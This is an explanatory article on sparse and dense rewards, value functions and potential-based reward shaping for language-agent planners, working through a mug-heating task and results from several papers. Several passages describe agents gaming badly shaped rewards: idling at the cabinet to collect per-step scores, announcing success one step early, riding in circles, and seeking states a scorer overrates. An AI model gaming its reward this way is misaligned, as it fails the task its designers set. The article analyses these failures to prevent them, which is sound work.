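# Dense and Sparse Rewards in Language-Agent Planning: Can a Learned Value Function Replace a Distant Goal?

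## How a language agent plans, and how reward differs from value

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, choosing each action after reading a text observation. The environment may be a web shop, a set of software tools or a simulated house. On long tasks the agent often learns only at the end whether it succeeded, so it has little indication of which earlier choices helped. A common remedy is to estimate at every step how well the task is going, and to choose actions using that estimate. Whether such an estimate can replace the distant goal depends on what it measures and how the designers use it. Explaining both requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward.

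### The loop, and what a planner adds

Much of the research uses a simulated household that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues presented in *ALFWorld* (2020). One task is "put a hot mug in cabinet". The agent reads a list of the furniture in the room, types a command, and gets a sentence back. If it goes to a countertop, the sentence lists what is on it, and if the command fails, the reply is only "Nothing happens". The agent never sees the whole room at once, so it has to keep track of what it has already read.

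*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for this loop. At step t, the agent has a history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of observations and actions. It draws its next action aₜ from its policy, which assigns each possible action a probability given that history. The environment then changes and returns a new observation oₜ₊₁. The episode ends when the agent reaches a final state or runs out of steps.

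The simplest agent proposes one action and carries it out. A planner compares several actions before acting, which requires three more parts: a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action; a scorer, which rates the predicted states; and a search procedure, which selects what to simulate and what to keep. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same arrangement in robotics, where the scorer may be a learned model or a hand-written rule.

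Proposing actions is a separate job, and it matters because there are so many possible actions. A prompt reproduced in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists 49 permitted actions at a single step of a task with a mug and a cabinet, including taking a saltshaker and walking to any of nine drawers. If every step offered 49, there would be about 14 billion sequences of six actions. A world model can predict where each sequence would lead but cannot pick out the sensible ones. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) therefore uses a policy, here a model that controls a robot, to propose actions and the world model to choose among them. On a subset of seven robot tasks, success stopped improving beyond sixteen proposals per decision, whereas the same world model had to score hundreds without a policy.

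Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built a complete planner of this kind for ALFWorld. At each step, a language model proposes a handful of actions, and a world model predicts the observation that would follow each one. A third call to a language model uses the goal, the history and the predicted observation to assign each action a cost from 0 to 100, where a low cost means that the action looks useful. The planner then gives each action a weight proportional to exp(−cost/λ), with λ set to 10. For example, if the agent is holding a cold mug and the costs are 20 for going to the microwave, 40 for going to the cabinet and 60 for opening a drawer, the weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A final call uses the candidates, predictions and weights to pick a candidate or write a new action. The agent executes that one action, observes the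 real result, and starts again.

The cost in this planner comes from a semantic value function, a trained or prompted model that takes a goal and a semantic state and returns a number for how promising the state is. A semantic state describes the world in words, or in objects and attributes. Lu and colleagues' planner simulates one step before scoring, while other planners simulate several. The number of simulated steps is the lookahead depth.

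Three search procedures recur in this literature, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey them all.

A greedy agent takes the action whose predicted next state scores highest and discards the rest. This needs little compute, but a single inaccurate score can make the agent choose the wrong action.

Beam search keeps the k best partial plans at each depth, extends each of them, and cuts the list back to k. With five proposals per state and a beam of three, a six-step plan requires 80 scores (5 at the first step and 15 at each later one). This search keeps a plan that looks second-best at an early step but drops one that looks fourth-best.

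Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of simulated futures over many rounds. In each round, it moves down the tree by choosing the action with the largest Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where Q is the average result, N is the number of visits and c is a constant. It then adds a new state, estimates the result from there, and includes that estimate in the average for every action along the path. The square-root term is large for actions with few visits, so the search keeps returning to actions it has rarely tried as well as to good ones.

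### One task in numbers

All three procedures need a score, and reinforcement learning has a precise account of what a good one would be. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A state s is a description of how the world stands, and it has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A reward R is a number that the agent receives after each action. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

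Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one, and at lower values it counts for less. Two forecasts of the return follow, both for an agent that acts by a given policy π:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | state s], the expected return from state s onward

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | state s, action a], the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then goes back to following π

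The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state.

Shridhar and colleagues' scripted expert splits a heating task, such as the mug task, into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the receptacle, and put the object in it. Assume the agent knows where everything is and the cabinet is open, so each subgoal takes one action. The reward is 1 when the hot mug goes into the cabinet and 0 at every other step. Assume also that at each step the agent takes the right action with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes a mistake that ruins the task, such as breaking the mug. With k steps left, the undiscounted value is the probability of getting all k right, 0.9ᵏ. Discounting multiplies that by γᵏ⁻¹.

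| State | Right action | Reward if it succeeds | V, γ = 1 | V, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the kitchen | Go to the countertop | 0 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| At the countertop, mug on it | Take the mug | 0 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Cold mug in hand | Go to the microwave | 0 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| At the microwave, mug cold | Heat the mug | 0 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| At the microwave, mug hot | Go to the cabinet | 0 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
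| At the cabinet, mug hot | Put the mug in | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the third row, without discounting, going to the microwave leads to a state worth 0.729, so its Q is 0.729 and its advantage is 0.729 − 0.656 = +0.073. A ruinous mistake has a Q of 0 and an advantage of −0.656. Weighted by how often the agent does each (0.9 and 0.1), the two advantages sum to zero, because V is the average Q under the policy.

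These values depend on the agent as well as the kitchen. The starting value is 0.94 for an agent that errs once in a hundred steps and 0.02 for one that errs half the time. The values also depend on the consequences of a mistake. In ALFWorld, a failed command often only wastes a step. If every mistake were like that and the agent had unlimited time, it would always succeed eventually, so without a discount V would be 1 in every row. Those values would be correct, but they wouldn't distinguish a good step from an idle one. Sutton and Barto set an exercise on this problem, in which a robot receives a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement because a slow escape earns the same reward as a fast one. With a discount of 0.95, the values in the mug task rise from 0.75 at the start to 0.99 at the cabinet, even when mistakes only waste steps.

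The requirement that a state include everything relevant also applies to text descriptions. For example, "At the cabinet, holding a mug" fits two situations with different values. If the mug is hot, one step remains and the value is 0.90. If it is cold, the agent has to go to the microwave, heat the mug, come back and put it away, so the value is 0.66. A scorer can't distinguish between these situations if the description leaves out the temperature.

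### What counts, and what forecasts it

The reward column in the table is zero for five of the six steps, while the value columns have a number in every row. Even when the environment gives no reward, the agent's probability of success from that step is well defined. This is why a value function might be able to replace a distant goal.

The two columns still show different things. The reward defines the task by specifying what the designers want, which in the mug task is only a hot mug in the cabinet. Value is a forecast of that reward. In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict. They add that agents should nevertheless choose actions by value, because the action with the highest immediate reward may bring little reward later. In the first five rows of the table, every action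 has an immediate reward of zero, so only the forecast distinguishes a good action from a bad one.

The environment supplies rewards directly, but an agent has to estimate values, which are forecasts, from experience or prior knowledge. The table is exact only because it assumes a known error rate and kitchen layout. A real agent knows neither, so its value function can be wrong in ways that the reward, by definition, cannot, though designers can choose a reward that fails to express what they want.

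Using the forecast as the reward changes the task. If the agent were rewarded after each action with the undiscounted V of its current state, it would receive 0.90 per step for standing at the cabinet with a hot mug. Checking its inventory there twenty times would earn 18, while putting the mug away would earn 1 and end the episode. Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. They advise putting knowledge about how to reach a goal into the initial policy or the initial value function rather than the reward. Potential-based shaping is a legitimate exception, which adds only the discounted change in a function of the state.

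The literature does not consistently distinguish "reward" from "value". *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward" for a measure of closeness to the goal, equal to 1 minus the distance between the current state and the goal state. In its benchmark, an expert's run receives a reward of t/T after t of its T steps. Halfway through the mug task, that reward is 0.50, compared with 0.73 in the table. Both numbers rise as the task advances, but the first is the fraction of steps completed and the second is one particular agent's chance of success. "Progress score" is a safer name for any such per-step number because it leaves open whether the number is a true value.

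### Scores for searching and rewards for training

The word "reward" is ambiguous in a second way, which Wei and colleagues trace through work on tree search. It can mean a score that a planner uses to choose among candidate plans within one episode and then discards. It can also mean a score that a training algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The adjustment carries over to every later task.

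An error in the score does more lasting damage when the score is a training reward than when it only guides search. For example, a scorer might ignore temperature and rate any mug near the cabinet highly. During search, it may send the agent to the cabinet with a cold mug. That can lose the episode, but the policy stays the same, and a better scorer would fix the problem at once. If training uses the same score as a reward, the policy learns to carry cold mugs to cabinets, in this kitchen and in others, and replacing the scorer later does not undo that.

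Liu and colleagues built one system of each kind. In the first, the policy and the world model stay frozen, and the agent simulates a few steps, reflects on the predicted result and then acts. In the second, reinforcement learning updates the policy, and the reward is the environment's own minus small penalties for each real and each simulated step. The second system also learns a value function. It uses the advantage to set how strongly each update raises or lowers an action's probability, but does not use the value estimate as reward. A value estimate can thus help with training without changing the definition of success.

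Search and training can overlap. Wei and colleagues describe systems that use search to find good solutions and then train the model on them, so a score meant for one problem also shapes the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues' planner keeps its parameters frozen but still changes its behaviour. It stores written notes on which steps worked and which failed, and reads the relevant ones before it proposes its next actions.

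## What makes a reward sparse or dense

The reward in the mug task is sparse because it is zero at almost every step. A dense reward is nonzero at most or all steps, but it helps only if it also carries information about what the task requires. An agent that received 0.01 for every command it typed would have a dense reward but would learn nothing from it about mugs or cabinets.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on where to place inspections in a long process, classifies supervision by how often the learner gets feedback. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees every step of an attempt but gets a label only for the final result. Under process supervision, each step is also labeled valid or invalid. Partial supervision provides a label every k steps. The paper's labels are correct by definition, so more labels always mean more information. This isn't guaranteed for rewards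 that a designer writes by hand or a model estimates, because those can be wrong.

### What a distant reward costs a planner

Suppose a planner has 5 candidate actions at every step and needs a plan of 10 steps. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible plans. If only one succeeds and the planner can score only finished plans, a blind search needs about 4.9 million evaluations on average. With a budget of 1,000 plans, it would find the successful plan about once in 9,800 runs.

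Now suppose the planner can score the actions at every step, and the action on the successful path always scores highest. A greedy search then needs only 50 evaluations, 5 at each of the 10 steps. Less frequent scores require more evaluations than this but fewer than a single reward at the end, because the planner has to try every combination of actions between one score and the next.

| When a perfect score is available | Evaluations to cover every option |
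|---|---|
| At every step | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Every 2 steps | 5 × 5² = 125 |
| Every 5 steps | 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 |
| Only at the end | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 |

A score reduces the search only if it distinguishes better actions from worse ones. If it rated all five actions equally at every step, the planner would still have 9.8 million plans to search.

How often a language model earns a terminal reward also depends on how well it already chooses actions. On a task that requires ten correct actions in a row, a model that picks the right action half the time succeeds in one attempt in 1,024, while one that picks it nine times in ten succeeds in about one in three. The same terminal reward can therefore be too rare to help one agent but adequate for another. During training, an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely can't learn from this reward until the agent first succeeds.

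### A frequent reward that made agents worse

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested frequency and information separately, using small neural networks rather than language models. In the main task, the agent has to cross a grid along a hidden path. It sees its own position and the goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode of at most 128 steps but changes in the next one, so the agent has to find the safe squares by trial and error and remember them.

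The experiment used four rewards:

- The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal.
- The aligned reward gives 0.1 for each step of forward progress along the path.
- The distractor reward keeps the 1 for the goal and adds about 0.0008 (0.1/128) each time the agent re-enters a square it already knows.
- The penalty reward keeps the 1 for the goal and subtracts about 0.008 (1/128) for each step off the path.

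Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six types of network for 20 million steps each, with ten random seeds per condition. Five of the six have some form of memory. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Network | Sparse | Aligned | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% | 0% |
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% | 0% |
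| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| No memory | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The aligned reward helped every network except the one without a memory, which could not retain what the reward had helped it find. Every network performed worse with the distractor than with the sparse reward, even though the agent received the distractor more often.

The distractor and aligned rewards are similar in frequency, but each distractor reward is 128 times smaller, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of information. The sparse reward is a better comparison for the distractor because both give 1 for reaching the goal, and the distractor only adds rewards that total at most about 0.16 after discounting. Those additional rewards were enough to make the agents revisit familiar squares.

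The penalty hurt performance even more. The agents learned to avoid falling off the path by staying on squares they knew to be safe until the episode ended. Without an exploration bonus, none of them reached the goal once in 20 million steps. An agent that doesn't yet know the path can't avoid every fall, but exploring was still well worthwhile. When the GatedDeltaNet agent also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares, it fell about seven times per episode, for total penalties of about 0.05, and reached the goal 58% of the time. The same bonus raised its success rate to 62% under the distractor and 63% under the sparse reward. Under the aligned reward, which already directed agents to the right squares, the bonus did not help GatedDeltaNet and lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%.

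These effects depend on the task. A similar distractor caused no collapse in a second environment, where the agent has to look at an object, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. The two networks that could learn this task from the sparse reward scored 76% and 86% with that reward, and 73% and 74% with the distractor, though scores varied widely between seeds.

A third task changed only the timing of the reward. The agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order, and the first mistake ends the episode. In one version it receives 0.1 for each correct symbol, and in the other the same total at the end. No network's success rate differed by more than two percentage points between the versions. Episodes were only 19 steps long, so the result may not carry over to long tasks, but it shows that a more frequent reward doesn't always help.

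### Structural and potential sparsity

Malegaonkar and colleagues propose two definitions of sparsity that don't depend on how often rewards occur. Both use a reward machine, a small set of internal states with rules for moving between them and issuing rewards as the agent acts.

A reward is structurally sparse if some reward machine can reproduce the agent's expected return without storing the history that the task requires. For the hidden path, a machine with a single state is enough. It issues 1 when the agent reaches the goal and keeps no record of the safe squares, even though the agent needs that record. In the symbol task, no machine can issue the right rewards without storing the sequence, so the reward is structurally dense. By this reasoning, the terminal reward in the mug task is structurally sparse, because a machine can check for a hot mug in the cabinet without recording which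 drawers the agent has searched.

A reward is potentially sparse if an agent that considers only its next reward would achieve a higher return with a potential-based term added to the reward. This term is the discounted change in some function of the state. If no such term would help the agent, the reward is potentially dense.

The symbol task gives an example of each. Suppose the agent has repeated four symbols correctly and receives its reward only at the end. A wrong fifth symbol ends the episode and brings 0.4 immediately, while a correct one brings nothing yet, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward will choose the wrong symbol. If it instead receives 0.1 immediately for each correct symbol, it will choose correctly. That version is dense in both senses, and Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that an agent needs no lookahead with such rewards. Some of their networks still learned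 both versions well because the training algorithm also estimates later rewards.

The definitions are hard to apply to a language agent because they require reasoning about every machine that could reproduce the return. Malegaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when observations are complex.

### Whether a learner needs a label for every step

The aligned reward worked because its designers knew the path to the goal. Most tasks don't come with step rewards, and collecting them is expensive, but a learner might be able to infer them from final results.

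Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. It uses half of them to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to every state and action, by making the numbers along each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's estimate Ĵ(π) of a policy's expected total reward J(π) satisfies

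|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ √(H³ · C(π) · ln(M/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidate reward models, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". To keep the error below ε, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ · C(π) · ln(M/δ) / ε². All else being equal, doubling the length of the task multiplies this number by eight. This growth is substantial but polynomial in H, whereas the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

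A reward model's errors can cancel in a single attempt. It might give too much credit for picking up the mug and too little for heating it, and still get the total right. The proof therefore relies on many attempts passing through the same state with different beginnings and endings. If the errors before that state vary between attempts, the errors after it can't cancel all of them, and some totals will be wrong.

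This is why the bound includes C(π), which measures how well the data cover the policy. C(π) is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π reaches that state and chooses that action to how often the policy that collected the data did so. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks at random among 5 actions, and π always picks the right one. If all 5 actions lead to the same next state, the ratio is 5 at every step. If every sequence of actions leads to its own state, as in the search tree above, the random agent completes the right path on average once in 9,765,625 attempts. C(π) is then 9,765,625, and the bound still holds but is useless in practice.

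Language models can fall into this bad case. Jia and colleagues note that when each action adds a token to the text and the state is all the text so far, covering the states essentially means covering whole attempts. Semantic states might ease the problem if their descriptions leave out nothing relevant, since many histories can end in the same state, such as "at the cabinet, holding a hot mug".

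The result also assumes that the data has already been collected. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend it to agents that gather their own data, and find a similar H³ growth under a related coverage condition. They also show that outcome rewards can be much harder to learn from than step rewards even when the horizon is short. Their example is a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown parameters. Known algorithms need about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, but with outcomes alone any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially in d. Doubling d multiplies the first number by four and roughly squares the second.

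In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that step labels have a more modest but more general advantage. By Guo's formula, a learner with only outcome labels for a chain of n reasoning steps needs about n/ln n times as many examples as one with step labels. That is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

Guo's claim is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues because n/ln n is within a polynomial factor of the horizon. The assumptions also differ. Jia and colleagues' learner produces a policy, and their theorem depends on coverage, while Guo's learner produces a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo assumes that two models can give the same final answers with the same probabilities and still differ in their intermediate steps. Guo argues that when this assumption fails, step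 labels have at most a constant-factor advantage.

However, the proof in the thesis does not establish the formula. For n steps, T examples and a constant d for the verifier's complexity, Guo's upper bound on the error with step labels is d·n·ln(T/n)/T, and the lower bound without them is d·n·ln(T)/T. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the second bound is about 1.5 times the first. In the longer derivation in the appendix, step labels even end up requiring more examples.

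Guo's experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, is the better evidence. Outcome labels required 4.8 ± 0.3 times as many examples for chains that averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong labels. The 6.7 figure is extrapolated from this formula, which roughly fits one benchmark.

Two other theoretical papers help explain when step labels matter. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads an attempt, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. If it predicts accurately, its reasoning must contain information about the individual steps, provided that there is no shortcut to the answer and the steps largely determine the outcome. In ALFWorld the steps often determine the outcome only weakly, because a failed command may waste a step without affecting success.

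*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examines a learner that sees the correct steps, which are more informative than a grade for each step. For a broad family of simple text generators, the number of examples this learner needs has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the chain of steps.

### Tests on language models

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of label is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found that both kinds led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more human feedback. They trained a process reward model on human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is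 the score for the whole solution.

The researchers then had a fixed model generate many solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one. This solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH. On recent science and mathematics exams, using the process reward model to choose among 100 solutions gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

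Those two reward models had different training data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Step labels gave clearly better results than outcome labels at every dataset size, even though they added little information. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so both kinds carried the same information about a correct solution. For an incorrect solution, step labels added only the location of the first error, which is at most log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, in a ten-step solution.

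Lightman and colleagues used their scores only to select finished solutions and did not train the generating model on them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse and dense rewards in training. In one experiment, a model has to produce a particular film quotation and receives a reward only if the exact words appear. The results depended heavily on how often the model produced the quotation before training. A model that started at 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that started at 0.3% reached only 0.7%. A model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples did not improve.

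Clay and colleagues then replaced the exact match with a measure of how many edits separate the output from the quotation. They call this reward dense, although the model still receives it only once, after it has finished writing, as it did with the exact match. The new reward does, however, distinguish a near miss from a poor attempt. With it, the model that had reached 10% reached almost 50%. But a model already trained to produce the quotation gave fewer exact matches with the edit-based reward than with the exact-match reward, probably because near misses earned almost as much as exact matches.

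Random rewards are the opposite case, since they can score every response without carrying any information. When Clay and colleagues trained a version of the OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a grade-school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%. A Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics improved under similar training. The researchers think this happens because random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, right or wrong.

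Their most striking result is on a single problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a reward for the correct final answer, and 92.2% after training with a reward that also gave partial credit for intermediate results.

This shows how much an informative reward can do, but under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers already knew the solution and had a second language model give credit for five specific parts of it. Nobody could build such a reward for a problem they didn't know how to solve.

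Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows, but their model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. They also tested a version they had trained to avoid the correct answer. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem in 128 attempts.

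## When a value estimate can stand in for the final reward

Partial credit was meant to lead Clay and colleagues' last model to a solution, but the model could earn it without finding one. How much damage a score can cause this way depends on what designers do with the final reward when they add the score.

### Supplement, search or replacement

Designers can keep the final reward and add the score to it during training, which is usually called reward shaping. The agent's total reward then still depends on whether the hot mug ends up in the cabinet.

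A score can also guide a search. A planner that simulates three steps of a ten-step task has to judge the states where its simulation stops, and it can use the score to do so. The environment or a test suite still determines whether the finished attempt succeeded. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) traces this use through classical search algorithms, Monte Carlo tree search and robot control. The final check limits the damage from a bad score if the agent can start again. For example, if the score leads to plans that work 30% of the time, five independent attempts with a reliable check will produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The check can detect a failure but can't help the agent recover if the first attempt breaks the only mug.

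Finally, the score can replace the final reward entirely. The agent maximizes the score, and nothing else in the system measures whether the task succeeded. This is the most convenient arrangement because nobody has to wait for the outcome or know how to check it, but it also needs the most reliable score.

### What replacement assumes

The case for replacement rests on four premises:

1. The value of a state already accounts for everything that follows from it.
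2. An agent that always chooses the best next state according to the optimal value function acts optimally.
3. A semantic value function approximates the optimal value function.
4. The approximation stays accurate in the states that the agent reaches by following it.

The first premise is true by definition. The optimal value function, V\*, gives the expected return from each state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

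V\*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV\*(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state.

The second premise is a theorem that follows from this equation. If the agent always takes an action that achieves the maximum, V\*(s₀) equals the expected first reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Expanding that value with the same equation gives the expected second reward, and so on until the episode ends, when no value remains. The agent's expected return is therefore exactly V\*(s₀), the best possible. When every reward before the last is zero, taking a maximizing action means choosing the action whose next state has the highest expected value.

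This argument holds only if the discount is below 1 or the agent has some other reason not to delay. Otherwise, when mistakes only waste steps, all actions in the mug task have the same value, and an agent that breaks ties badly can wander around the kitchen forever without losing value.

The other two premises are empirical. A language model's rating of a state may have little to do with V\*. Even a score learned from real episodes usually estimates the value under the policy that produced them, which can rank states differently from V\*. The fourth premise is harder to satisfy than accuracy on a test set, because an agent that seeks high scores will also seek states that the scorer overrates. A planner also needs its world model to predict the next state correctly. Later sections cover the evidence on both premises. Designers can avoid the need for either premise by adding the score to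 the final reward in the right way.

### Rewarding the change in a score

Suppose the agent is at the countertop with the mug in front of it. Five actions remain: take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to the cabinet, and put the mug inside. A scorer rates similarity to the goal at 0.5 now, and the score rises by 0.1 after each action, reaching 1.0 after the last.

If the agent receives this score at every step, finishing earns 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 4.0, or 5.0 with the final reward of 1. An agent that stops at the cabinet and waits there for 20 steps earns 3.0 on the way and another 18 while waiting, as in the earlier example of checking the inventory. Waiting therefore earns 21.0 in total, more than finishing does even with the final reward.

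Now suppose the agent receives only the change in the score, and the score counts as zero once the episode ends. Each of the first four actions earns 0.1, and waiting earns nothing. The step that ends the episode takes the score from 0.9 to 0, so its reward is −0.9.

| Reward | Finish in five steps | Wait 20 steps, then time out |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Final reward plus score at every step | 5.0 | 21.0 |
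| Final reward plus change in score | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row is the first row minus 0.5, the score of the starting state. The agent can't change that score, so it has the same reason to finish as it would with the final reward alone.

This is a case of a general theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. At each step, add

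F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. In an episode of three steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of the final state is zero, the new return G′ is related to the original return G by

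G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

This holds for every episode, so it also holds on average for every policy. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in seminar slides on the theorem. The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate. A poor potential can slow down learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

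Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that if nothing more is known about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look optimal. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving toward its goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1 and a move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, so going forward and back again yields a total of 1. If moving away also subtracts 3, the same round trip yields −2, the same total as without the added rewards.

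### Conditions that are easy to miss

The proof relies on two conditions, and an implementation can break either of them without any visible error.

The discount in the shaping term has to match the discount in the return. Suppose the return uses γ = 0.95 but the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no discount. Picking up the mug adds 0.1, and putting it back one step later subtracts 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.095. The agent can therefore increase its return slightly each time it repeats the two actions.

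The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including at time limits and failures. Suppose the agent can end the episode by announcing that it is done. The scorer gives the finished kitchen only 0.7, because the mug is out of sight in the cabinet, and the designers multiply all scores by ten to strengthen the signal. If they leave the final potential in place, putting the mug away earns 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) + 1 = 3. Announcing success at the cabinet with the mug still in hand earns 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4, so the agent will stop one step before the goal. If they set the final potential to zero, finishing earns −4 and stopping early earns −5, a difference of exactly the final reward of 1.

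Without a discount, it is enough for all endings to have the same potential. With a discount, that shared potential must also be zero, because otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on when the episode ends. A positive potential favours early endings and a negative one favours late endings.

### Potentials from language models

The theorem is useful for language-model scores because it holds even when the scores are wrong. Reward functions that language models write directly as code don't usually have this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its own generated rewards, which include terms such as a penalty for making no progress, lack it. It also notes that bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which course of action is best.

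*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses the protected form. A language model breaks a task into subgoals and rates the current state's progress toward the active one from 0 to 1. The potential is this rating times a constant, and a separate policy learns from the environment's reward plus the shaping term. The researchers tested the guarantee on a three-state problem with four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the original rewards. The best policy stayed the same with all four.

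However, the design departs from the theorem in two ways. First, it leaves the potential of the final state in the calculation. One test sets the potential to 1 everywhere and gives a shaped value of 0.71 for the starting state. With a discount of 0.9 and an original value of 0.90, the theorem predicts 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The difference of 0.81 is the final state's potential, discounted over two steps. It did no harm in that test, but a potential of −2 for the final state and 0 elsewhere would have reversed the result, making finishing worth less (−0.72) than moving back and forth between the first two states forever (−0.47).

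The second problem arises when the subgoal changes. The shaping term rates both the old and the new state against the old subgoal, but the next term rates the new state against the new subgoal, so the two ratings of that state don't cancel. If the agent has just completed one subgoal (rated 1) and made no progress on the next (rated 0), it keeps a bonus of about 1, even if the completed subgoal contributes nothing to the task.

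Such subgoals were common when the researchers tested the planner on 20 grid-world tasks. The plans had eight subgoals on average, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the reference solution, although the matching relied on shared words and may have missed some paraphrases. Rating the new state against the new subgoal would correct the sum. Hounwanou and colleagues leave the question of whether their rewards speed up learning to later work.

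Another complication is that designers may want to improve the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that reads images and text to build its potential, then updates the potential throughout training. It relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. By contrast, *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using a learned model of response length as a potential, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

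The telescoping sum explains how both can be right. The terms cancel as long as the number added when the agent enters a state is the same number subtracted when it leaves. If an update raises a state's score from 0.6 to 0.8 while the agent is there, and the system looks up the score again when the agent leaves, the agent is left with a penalty of 0.2. Storing the score on arrival prevents this. Updating only between episodes also works, but the learner's own value estimates, which are shifted by Φ, go out of date with each update.

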